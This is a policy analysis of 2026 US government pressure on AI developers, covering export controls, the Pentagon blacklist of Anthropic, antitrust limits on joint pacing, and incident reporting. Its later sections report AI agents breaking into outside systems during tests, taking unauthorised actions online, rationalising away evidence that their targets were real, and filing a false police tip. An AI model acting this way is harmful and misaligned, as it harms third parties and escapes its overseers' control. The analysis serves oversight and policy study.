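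A request is more flexible than an order. OpenAI could discuss the terms with officials every day, and there were no reports of a ban on its foreign staff using the model. But a request needs no legal basis, so a court has much less to review. Anthropic's customer could at least point to a letter and the laws cited in it.

OpenAI also gave up less by complying. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw a product that the public had been using for three days, but asked OpenAI only to delay one. OpenAI had reportedly supported the draft testing order in May, so it might well have agreed to the delay even if nothing had happened to Anthropic.

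Still, the Anthropic case must have made refusal look riskier. A person familiar with the order told Axios that its ultimate effect was that "companies will not screw with the White House". In July the Democratic congressman Ami Bera asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order.

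Anthropic's own behaviour is better evidence of a lasting effect. On 12 June it turned down a request to withdraw Fable. In September it apparently complied with a US government request to keep new models from British testers until American officials had seen them.

### The Pentagon's blacklist

In its dispute with the Defense Department, Anthropic wanted a safety restriction and the government resisted it. The company had a $200 million contract with the department and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission for all lawful uses.

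On 27 February 2026 Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Hegseth made the formal decision on 3 March, and his department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The government had never before applied the supply-chain-risk label to an American business.

The Pentagon's designation put more pressure on Anthropic than cancelling one contract would have, because it also prohibited defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that contractors may struggle to tell whether this covers products such as accounting software that runs on Claude, and that some may drop Anthropic entirely to be safe. The Pentagon could therefore use its purchasing power to drive away customers whose contracts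 with Anthropic had nothing to do with the dispute.

Two courts disagreed about whether the designation was lawful. Hegseth had relied on two laws, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under one of them. That law requires a threat from an adversary, and she found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her ruling allows the Pentagon to end its purchases but not to punish the company beyond the contract.

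On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The second law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful terms that officials disliked.

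On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In the meantime, the designation upheld in Washington stays in force. On 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

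The contract failed as leverage, since Anthropic kept both restrictions. Anthropic itself estimates that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but investors were not put off. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, about 400 times the value of the Pentagon contract.

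In July, OpenAI said its contracts with the Pentagon ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon seems to have accepted roughly the same limits that it had blacklisted Anthropic for demanding. This may be because the contracts differ in who decides whether a use is prohibited, or because the dispute was partly about Anthropic itself, as Judge Lin found.

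### How much did the pressure change?

Each measure worked by making the developer's fallback worse.

| Measure | What the developer stood to lose by refusing | What it conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklist of Anthropic, March | A $200 million contract and work for defence contractors | Nothing on its two restrictions |
| Export controls on Anthropic, June | Sales of its two newest models | A new filter, more testing help and more reporting |
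| Request to OpenAI, June | Nothing stated, but possible export controls | 13 days of limited release |

Anthropic gave up more when it had more to lose, as the theory predicts. Time also mattered, since each day offline cost it sales and worried the investors it hoped to attract. But the government's demands differed too. Conceding on autonomous weapons would have meant giving up something Anthropic had publicly called a matter of principle, while adding a filter did not.

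Its fallback was also better than the shutdown made it look, because it could still sell its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

### What did the government lose?

The government gave up some of its own access. Federal agencies were among the organisations that got Mythos back on 26 June, so they had presumably spent two weeks without it, as had companies that were using it to repair software the country depends on. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that an order meant to stop hackers ended up hurting the people who defend against them. Rozenshtein also pointed out that a ban on foreign employees could keep the model from some of the researchers needed to fix it.

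The Pentagon's loss was harder to see because the military did not stop using Claude immediately. It used Claude in operations against Iran even after the contract talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker repeats. A buyer that keeps relying on a product weakens its own threat to stop using it.

Washington also lost some trust abroad. European lawmakers called the shutdown a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to have its own AI. According to an article in Lawfare, the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as free of export-control risk. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, recommended that customers around the world use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". Advertisements show what companies think will sell, but there are no figures yet on how many foreign customers have switched.

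American rivals probably gained little from the June order. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale while Fable was offline, but officials then held back its successor, GPT-5.6, which reached the public eight days after Fable returned. The Pentagon dispute offered rivals a bigger opportunity, since contractors that had to remove Claude needed a replacement. Foreign and open-weight developers may have benefited most, because their models seemed less vulnerable to a sudden American order.

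The government's reputation for fair dealing is harder to measure. Anthropic had tested Fable with officials and told them the launch date, but still got only 90 minutes' notice. Hegseth then celebrated the shutdown as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Other developers could reasonably conclude that cooperating with one department offers little protection if another dislikes them. The departments also disagreed with each other. In September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

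### Quick and informed, or arbitrary?

The best argument for dealing with companies one at a time is speed. Officials shut Fable down about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, and no legislature or ordinary rulemaking could have acted that quickly. They could also fit the remedy to the model, restoring access for trusted partners first and the public later. Legislators writing a statute a year earlier might not have anticipated a public model that differed from a restricted one only in its safeguards.

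The talks also led Anthropic to begin working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score jailbreaks, which other developers could use. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to find. If Anthropic's results are right, Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first measure. If the scale had existed in June, the two sides could have argued about the jailbreak's score instead of whether Amodei was taking the problem seriously.

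The decision was less informed than its defenders suggest. Kessler said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, but he confirmed that the letter had gone out without an interagency review, though the rules did not require one. Most of the known technical work by CAISI and the NSA came after the shutdown. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard way to evaluate such risks and the lack of proportionate remedies, which leave officials with emergency controls and private pressure.

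Some critics of the order supported government oversight of AI. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* supports oversight that others can review, but objects that officials chose the "least answerable instrument" they had. Days before the letter, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. Officials who disliked Anthropic for other reasons took part in the argument over Fable, so even a sound decision was going to look like a vendetta to some people.

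The effect on disclosure could be more damaging in the long run. The shutdown began with a flaw that Amazon found and reported. An engineer there told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked that the company had "snitched". The next company to find a flaw in a partner's model, or its own, has a reason to understate it or to fix it before telling anyone in government. Developers might also test less thoroughly to avoid finding problems that the government could ask them about.

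So far Anthropic has increased its disclosures. It promised to report significant jailbreaks, invited outside researchers to submit them, and by the end of September had made public four cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. But Anthropic was threatened with renewed controls if it failed to report, and the other developers had made no such deal with Lutnick. If one of them has chosen not to disclose a flaw, there will be no public record of it.

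## May developers bargain as a group, and who gains if they do?

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each dealt with the US government separately, and each soon accepted limits on a model. Developers could instead agree on a common position before officials approach them. US law lets competitors lobby together, but it can forbid them from jointly withholding products, even for safety reasons.

### How developers already cooperate

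Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined, and each of the six has a board seat. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), a member must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work and intend to contribute. xAI and Nvidia, which signed the White House accord, had no seat.

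The Forum is small, with revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, less than a third of what CAISI gets. Its founders and several philanthropic donors set up a separate $12 million fund for safety research. One grant supported a 322-question test of whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research.

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to tell each other about ways around their models' safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and dangerous abilities such as helping to make biological weapons. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and used them to improve their safeguards. It gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether members share their worst problems or only the easy ones. The Forum planned to let other frontier developers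 try the arrangement.

None of this requires a member to tell a government anything. In May the Frontier Model Forum (2026) described information sharing and incident reporting as "distinct, complementary tools".

The members also use the Forum to protect their sales. By April 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were sharing information there about rivals that train cheaper models on the answers of better ones, a practice called distillation, according to City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*. One reason to stop this is safety, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards. But Chinese copies also undercut the three companies' prices, and an outsider can't easily tell which reason mattered more.

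Later in 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released a scale for rating jailbreaks that help hackers. It uses the same four measures as the draft that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began after the Fable shutdown. The Forum's announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, quotes executives from every member except Meta.

Three members want to go further and set up a standards body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It would be modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic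 AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they now plan to proceed without it and hope to start the body by early 2027.

The comparison with FINRA overstates the new AI body's authority. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. But a developer that disliked the AI body's rules could stay out.

### Who wants common rules?

Anthropic has asked for more than any other developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably that day.

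Their positions differed. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. OpenAI had already been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, apparently about safety measures rather than a general slowdown, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

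The companies split again in November over the Paris call for AI safety and security. Anthropic and OpenAI signed it, along with Mistral of France, Cohere of Canada and six governments. They promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed.

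Commercial interest explains some of this pattern. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival would lose half its lead if it paused alone for three months, but would keep its full lead if everyone paused. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may be sincere about the danger and still have chosen the remedy that does the least harm to his company's commercial position.

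Other companies have more to lose from a common pace. A developer that is behind would give up its chance to catch up. Nvidia might sell fewer chips if its customers trained new models less often. Meta publishes the weights of some of its models and cannot recall them, so a rule that requires certainty before release is harder on it than on a company that sells access to a closed model.

But market position cannot explain everything. Google is one of the leaders and helped plan the standards body, yet it did not sign the Paris call. Mistral and Cohere signed it even though they are well behind the leaders. Their home governments signed too, while Google's did not, so companies may partly be following the governments they most need to please.

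### When is cooperation illegal?

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Suppose two developers each plan to release a better model in March. Both would rather wait until September, but each fears losing customers to the other. If they agree to wait, neither faces that risk, and customers spend six more months paying for the older models. The agreement removes the pressure to improve their products, so its economic effect is like that of two factories agreeing to produce less. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that plaintiffs could describe pacing as a restriction on output or innovation.

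A developer that decides on its own to wait does not break antitrust law, and normally neither does a rival that sees this and independently does the same. Antitrust law applies to agreements between developers, including unwritten ones.

Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good. Courts judge most others by the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies must then show a benefit, such as a product that customers can trust. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

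Safety is a weak defence for an agreement that limits competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court held that companies cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, because Congress had already chosen competition. Developers that agree to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

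Safety standards are easier to defend under antitrust law, because they can help customers compare products and leave companies free to compete in meeting them. How the standards are set also matters. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical pipe packed a standards meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipe out of an influential safety code. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that antitrust law applied to their conduct. A standards body controlled by three leading AI developers would face antitrust questions if its rules excluded a cheaper rival.

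No court has ruled on an agreement about AI safety, so the likely results below are predictions from cases in other industries.

| What rivals do together | Likely result under antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Ask Congress for a safety law | Protected, even if the law would hurt a competitor |
| Warn each other about a jailbreak | Usually lawful, if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Agree how to test for hacking ability | Usually lawful, if the process is fair and each decides when to release |
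| Agree not to release a model that fails the test | Uncertain; depends on the test and who controls it |
| Agree that nobody will release before a certain date | Probably unlawful |
| Agree on a limit to how capable models may be | Probably unlawful |

A 1961 Supreme Court decision established the protection for joint lobbying, so developers can bargain with a government as a group over what a law should say. They take a much bigger risk if they carry out the same terms under a private agreement while they wait for the law.

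An older statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offers some help. It makes courts apply the rule of reason to certain joint research and standard-setting, and it spares participants who notify the government from paying triple damages. Holland & Knight considers this protection partial, but Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the recent debate suggests.

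### The waiver and the lawsuit

Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination on pace would be "legally challenging", and he wanted the government to mediate between the labs "or at least enable" their discussions. The government would not need to take part, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Because laws take time, Amodei argued, companies "can and should voluntarily work together" on standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

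Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. Chris Lehane, the company's policy chief, said the same about its talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The two companies may agree about the law more than it seems, since comparing safety methods probably needs no exemption but a joint limit on the rate of progress probably does.

It is unclear who could grant developers protection from antitrust suits. The Justice Department and the FTC can say that they will not sue, but customers and state governments can sue without them. Only Congress can block those suits. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Bloomberg reported that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. The exemption would let companies warn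 each other, but its reported terms would not cover an agreement to slow AI development.

Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have asked whether an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for a waiver a ruse, though they accept that companies could hold safety talks if the talks were structured properly.

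Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI (by then also known as SpaceXAI) and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They say the companies agreed to slow down and so made subscriptions less valuable. They argue that antitrust law does not allow "competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

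The plaintiffs are concerned about AI safety. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled safety. The plaintiffs accept that developers may ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), but they oppose a "shortcut" that replaces each company's responsibility for its own products with collective restraint.

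Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their case from the companies' public statements. Such statements are easy to prove, but a chief executive who praises a rival's essay has not necessarily agreed to anything. Altman promised to bring in outside evaluators, which each company can do alone. Musk doubted that research would slow at all. The plaintiffs have better evidence in a July statement in which leading labs admitted to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. It suggests that the companies had a motive to make an agreement, but not that they made one.

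The plaintiffs would also have to show that the agreement did harm, for example by identifying a model it delayed. That will be difficult, since new models kept appearing that autumn and OpenAI had its own safety reasons for pausing work. Even so, the possible damages are large enough to worry a company's lawyers. If an illegal delay cost each of ten million subscribers $10, the loss would be $100 million, and antitrust law would triple it to $300 million.

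The companies did not immediately comment on the suit, and no ruling has been reported since.

Eleven days after the suit, the companies signed the White House accord, which includes a clause on regular meetings. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that this clause could serve as the waiver Amodei wanted, which would make it the most important part of the accord.

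The clause would be a weak waiver, because the accord is not a statute and the president cannot cancel a customer's right to sue by signing it. Oil companies tried a similar defence in 1940, saying that federal officials had known of their joint scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court ruled that officials' tacit approval gave no immunity, because Congress had specified how companies could get it. The clause also covers standards, not pace. It may still help the companies show that their meetings have a legitimate purpose, and it makes a federal lawsuit over those meetings less likely.

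### A pledge that needed no government

Embedded evaluators avoid most of these problems, because a company can let outsiders in without consulting its rivals. Amodei promised to give a team from an organisation such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess its training methods as well as its finished models. He compared the team to the supervisors regulators place inside large banks. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

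The pledge was easy to match because nobody had settled the terms. By October both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They feared leaks of trade secrets, but an evaluator may need some of those secrets to judge a model's risks. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about what evaluators could not see.

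The next day Anthropic announced that METR had started. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more flexible.

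Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic is creating three levels of access, and most of these organizations will get less access than METR. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

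| Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| More internal information | Without approval, apart from removals that the evaluator can dispute publicly | None |
| Similar to an employee's | Without approval, apart from removals that the evaluator can dispute publicly | METR |

METR's terms are stronger than anything the accord requires, and METR can see how a company works day to day, which a government tester with only a copy of a model cannot. But Anthropic chose its evaluator and can end the arrangement. As of mid-October, OpenAI had only promised its version, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting. OpenAI could keep that promise with much narrower access, so its terms will be a good test of whether one company's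 example binds another.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) explains why he thinks rivals copy each other. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then usually take an interest in it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some recruits name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. If this mechanism works, it should work best for practices that recruits and customers can see, which is another reason to publish an evaluator's terms.

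### Do common rules protect the public or the leaders?

Critics of joint bargaining fear regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests and not the public's. They fear that a few developers will write rules that they can easily afford and newcomers can't. If audits and evaluators cost $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.05% of it on them, while one with $50 million spends 20%. The rule may benefit the large company by burdening its smaller competitors, even if it doesn't improve safety.

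Some of the arrangements so far give grounds for this suspicion. The Forum admits only companies that can already operate at the frontier. Three of its members are designing the new standards body, and they also commented on a draft of the August testing framework before smaller companies had heard the terms.

Systematic research on AI lobbying is more limited. In 2024 Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and two colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. Fifteen said companies shape policy through agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials consider. The experts mainly worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules, no rules or rules with the wrong priorities. Interviews like these can show how influence might work, but not how often it changed a decision.

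Events in the United States in 2026 fit the fear that developers will bargain for weak rules better than the fear that they will bargain for heavy rules that shut out new competitors. Companies reportedly pressed for a shorter testing window, and Meta's chief executive reportedly drafted an accord without penalties. Neither would do much to keep newcomers out. The two kinds of capture call for opposite remedies, because exempting small companies helps against heavy rules but makes weak rules weaker.

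Amodei has repeatedly said that regulation should put fewer hurdles in front of developers that are not at the frontier, according to an article in Lawfare. This would protect most start-ups, but it would do less for a company that has nearly caught up with the leaders, which is the kind of rival the leaders have most reason to fear.

Supporters of common rules answer that a shared rule would remove the penalty for caution that developers face in the waiting game. Rules for a few companies are also easier to check. Placing six evaluators at each of the accord's six signatories would take 36 people. Doing the same at fifty companies would take 300, and there may not be that many qualified people to hire.

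Anthropic's latest proposals are hard to explain by regulatory capture alone. Amodei wants legislation to include speed limits that stop AI systems from taking over the development of their successors, and Anthropic is among the companies closest to building such systems. He also opposes a broad federal override of state laws, according to thezvi, although a large company would normally prefer one set of national rules to fifty sets of state rules. But a speed limit that applied to everyone could also preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when it took effect.

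Better evidence would come from how much the rules burden the companies that wrote them. If the new standards body made Google or Anthropic delay an important model while a rival was about to release one, it would be hard to call its rules a barrier for outsiders. The critics would have a much stronger case if only non-members ever failed its tests. Researchers could also compare what compliance costs companies of different sizes and count how many new developers reach the frontier before and after a rule takes effect.

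Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could also publish their private comments on the draft testing framework, with any security details removed. Requests for stronger tests would support their claim to be acting for safety, but requests for shorter waits and higher thresholds for rivals would not.

Market positions will also change. A leading company's support for a common pace is weak evidence that it is committed to it, because the pace protects its lead. The evidence would be stronger if the company still supported the same rule after falling six months behind.

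## How do governments find out about incidents inside the companies?

In 2026, governments learned of AI incidents mostly from the companies responsible, often months later. Incident information is harder to bargain for than testing access because officials cannot ask about a break-in they have never heard of, and the only clear record of it may be in the developer's own logs. When officials want to test a model, they can request it by name and see whether they receive it.

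The company also has good reasons to keep quiet, because a report gives evidence to regulators, victims and their lawyers. Jay Clayton, the head of Trump's AI task force, said of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). In October the FTC demanded documents on safety incidents from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both publicly disclosed theirs.

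Officials learn little when a developer reports no incidents. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that the developer had a serious incident this quarter, and a 30% chance that it would find and report one if it happened. If they hear nothing, the chance of an incident is still 41%. If the developer would find and report 90% of its incidents, hearing nothing would lower the chance to 9%. Silence is therefore reassuring only when a developer searches well and reports what it finds, and outsiders cannot check either of these.

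### The incidents of 2026

| What happened | Event | Company found out | Victim or government told | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: break-in during a test | January | August | Date not given | September |
| Anthropic: break-ins at three organisations | April or later | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Google: breach involving Gemini | May | Not given | Not given | About September |
| Anthropic: incomplete visa applications to the State Department | May to August | Late September | By 9 October | 9 October |
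| OpenAI: break-in at an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September |
| OpenAI: break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face already knew | 16 July |
| Anthropic: false homicide tip to police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| OpenAI: unauthorised activity on a German wiki | Not given | Weeks before publication | Not given | By 9 September |
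| Meta: testing incident | Not given | Not given | Not given | By end of September |

Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems and announced it four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. That disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic found three break-ins within two days. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed them.

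A government can also find out by testing a model itself. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, UK AISI reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute did not need Anthropic to tell it about the incident, though its own test had caused it.

The table is far from complete. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga writes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October, and that about half affected an outside party. Based on his own tally, he estimates that the true number is probably above 80. His company sells protection against such incidents, and he did not publish the list behind that figure in the article.

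### Where the time went

Three of the cases have dates precise enough to separate the time a company took to notice an incident from the time it then took to tell anyone. The last column shows how much sooner the victim would have heard if the company had been required to give notice within 72 hours of discovering the incident.

| Case | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice | Time saved by a 72-hour rule |
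|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations (earliest break-in) | At least 85 days | 3 days | None |
| Medicare portal | At most 54 days | At least 29 days | At least 26 days |
| Philadelphia police | 72 days | 9 days | 6 days |

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI took 84 days to notify his government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. That count mixes American and Australian dates, and the gap was 83 days when both dates are in Australian time.

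In two of the three cases, most of the delay came before the company knew anything was wrong. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't shorten that delay. It might even discourage companies from searching, since they don't have to report incidents they never find. Anthropic found the three break-ins quickly once it searched in July, which suggests that it could have found them much earlier if it had looked.

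Incidents are hard to find, however. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 test records and missed the January break-in. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records, which turned up no other case as serious (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI found the Medicare break-in while reviewing billions of agent runs.

These delays cannot show which developer is safest. Anthropic has the most rows in the table, which may mean that its models misbehaved more often or that it searched harder and published more. Google and Meta have one row each and hardly any dates. The companies also supply the discovery dates, and each can decide whether "discovery" means the first automated alert or the day its lawyers agreed on what had happened.

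The Medicare case shows that a government can be slow too. According to documents released by the Australian parliament and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. The agency read the email almost 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on the fifth day and rated the impact low. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on the ninth day.

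Officials also worried about publicity, and the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the incident unless both sides agreed. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* reports that Albanese announced the incident himself in New York on 23 September, after what he called a "frank" talk with Sam Altman. A government that learns of an incident privately may therefore keep it from the public, at least for a time.

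### Who has to report, and how fast?

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and a similar New York law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and the 2025 code of practice adds deadlines for the companies that sign it.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
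|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Injury or death from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer and so raises such a risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency office; for the 24-hour notice, an authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation |
| AI Act and code of practice, EU | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cyber breach; death; other serious harm | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
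| RAISE Act, New York | Much like California's | 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Task force statement, US | Security incidents involving a company's models | "Immediately" | Affected parties and apparently the government | None named |

The state laws require companies to report incidents quickly, but they cover only a narrow range of incidents. Axios reported in September that they did not cover what happened at Hugging Face. Nobody was injured there, and lawyers could argue over whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the way that SB 53 describes. It would be even harder to argue that either law covers the false tip in Philadelphia.

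The Hugging Face attack comes closer to meeting the European trigger for a report, which is a serious cyber breach. If the code applied, OpenAI had until 25 July to send the AI Office a first report. A company could argue that the European duties were meant for products on the market, and that these models were unreleased. The Commission could not fine developers under these rules until 2 August, so the attack came too early to test them fully.

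What governments find out depends largely on how a company classifies an incident. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident but the German wiki case as misalignment, meaning that a model had pursued its task in ways its developer did not want. It therefore handled the wiki case more like a research finding. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki case for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI said that there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment, which was an overstatement, as The Next Web noted, because OpenAI had signed the EU code.

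On 16 September OpenAI published its own reporting rules and six cases. An Australian official, quoting news reports, wrote that OpenAI would disclose cases within six business days if they were ready and within twelve if they needed a minor investigation. Cases that affect a third party go on a slower track, and OpenAI intends to publish a first notice of them "as soon as possible". This gives a victim time to fix its systems before criminals read about the flaw, but it also leaves the cases that matter most to outsiders without a fixed date. The six cases did not include the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI had known about for at least a month.

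Fast reports are often wrong. In July Anthropic said that three break-ins by its models were closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models, and that the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew part of that account after finding that the models had explained away strong evidence that the targets were real. It blamed the mistake partly on wanting to disclose quickly.

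At a government workshop in May, the Frontier Model Forum warned against deadlines too short for thorough analysis (slides published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). The EU code deals with this by having companies send a brief first report and add to it later, which lets a victim start repairs before anyone understands why the model acted as it did.

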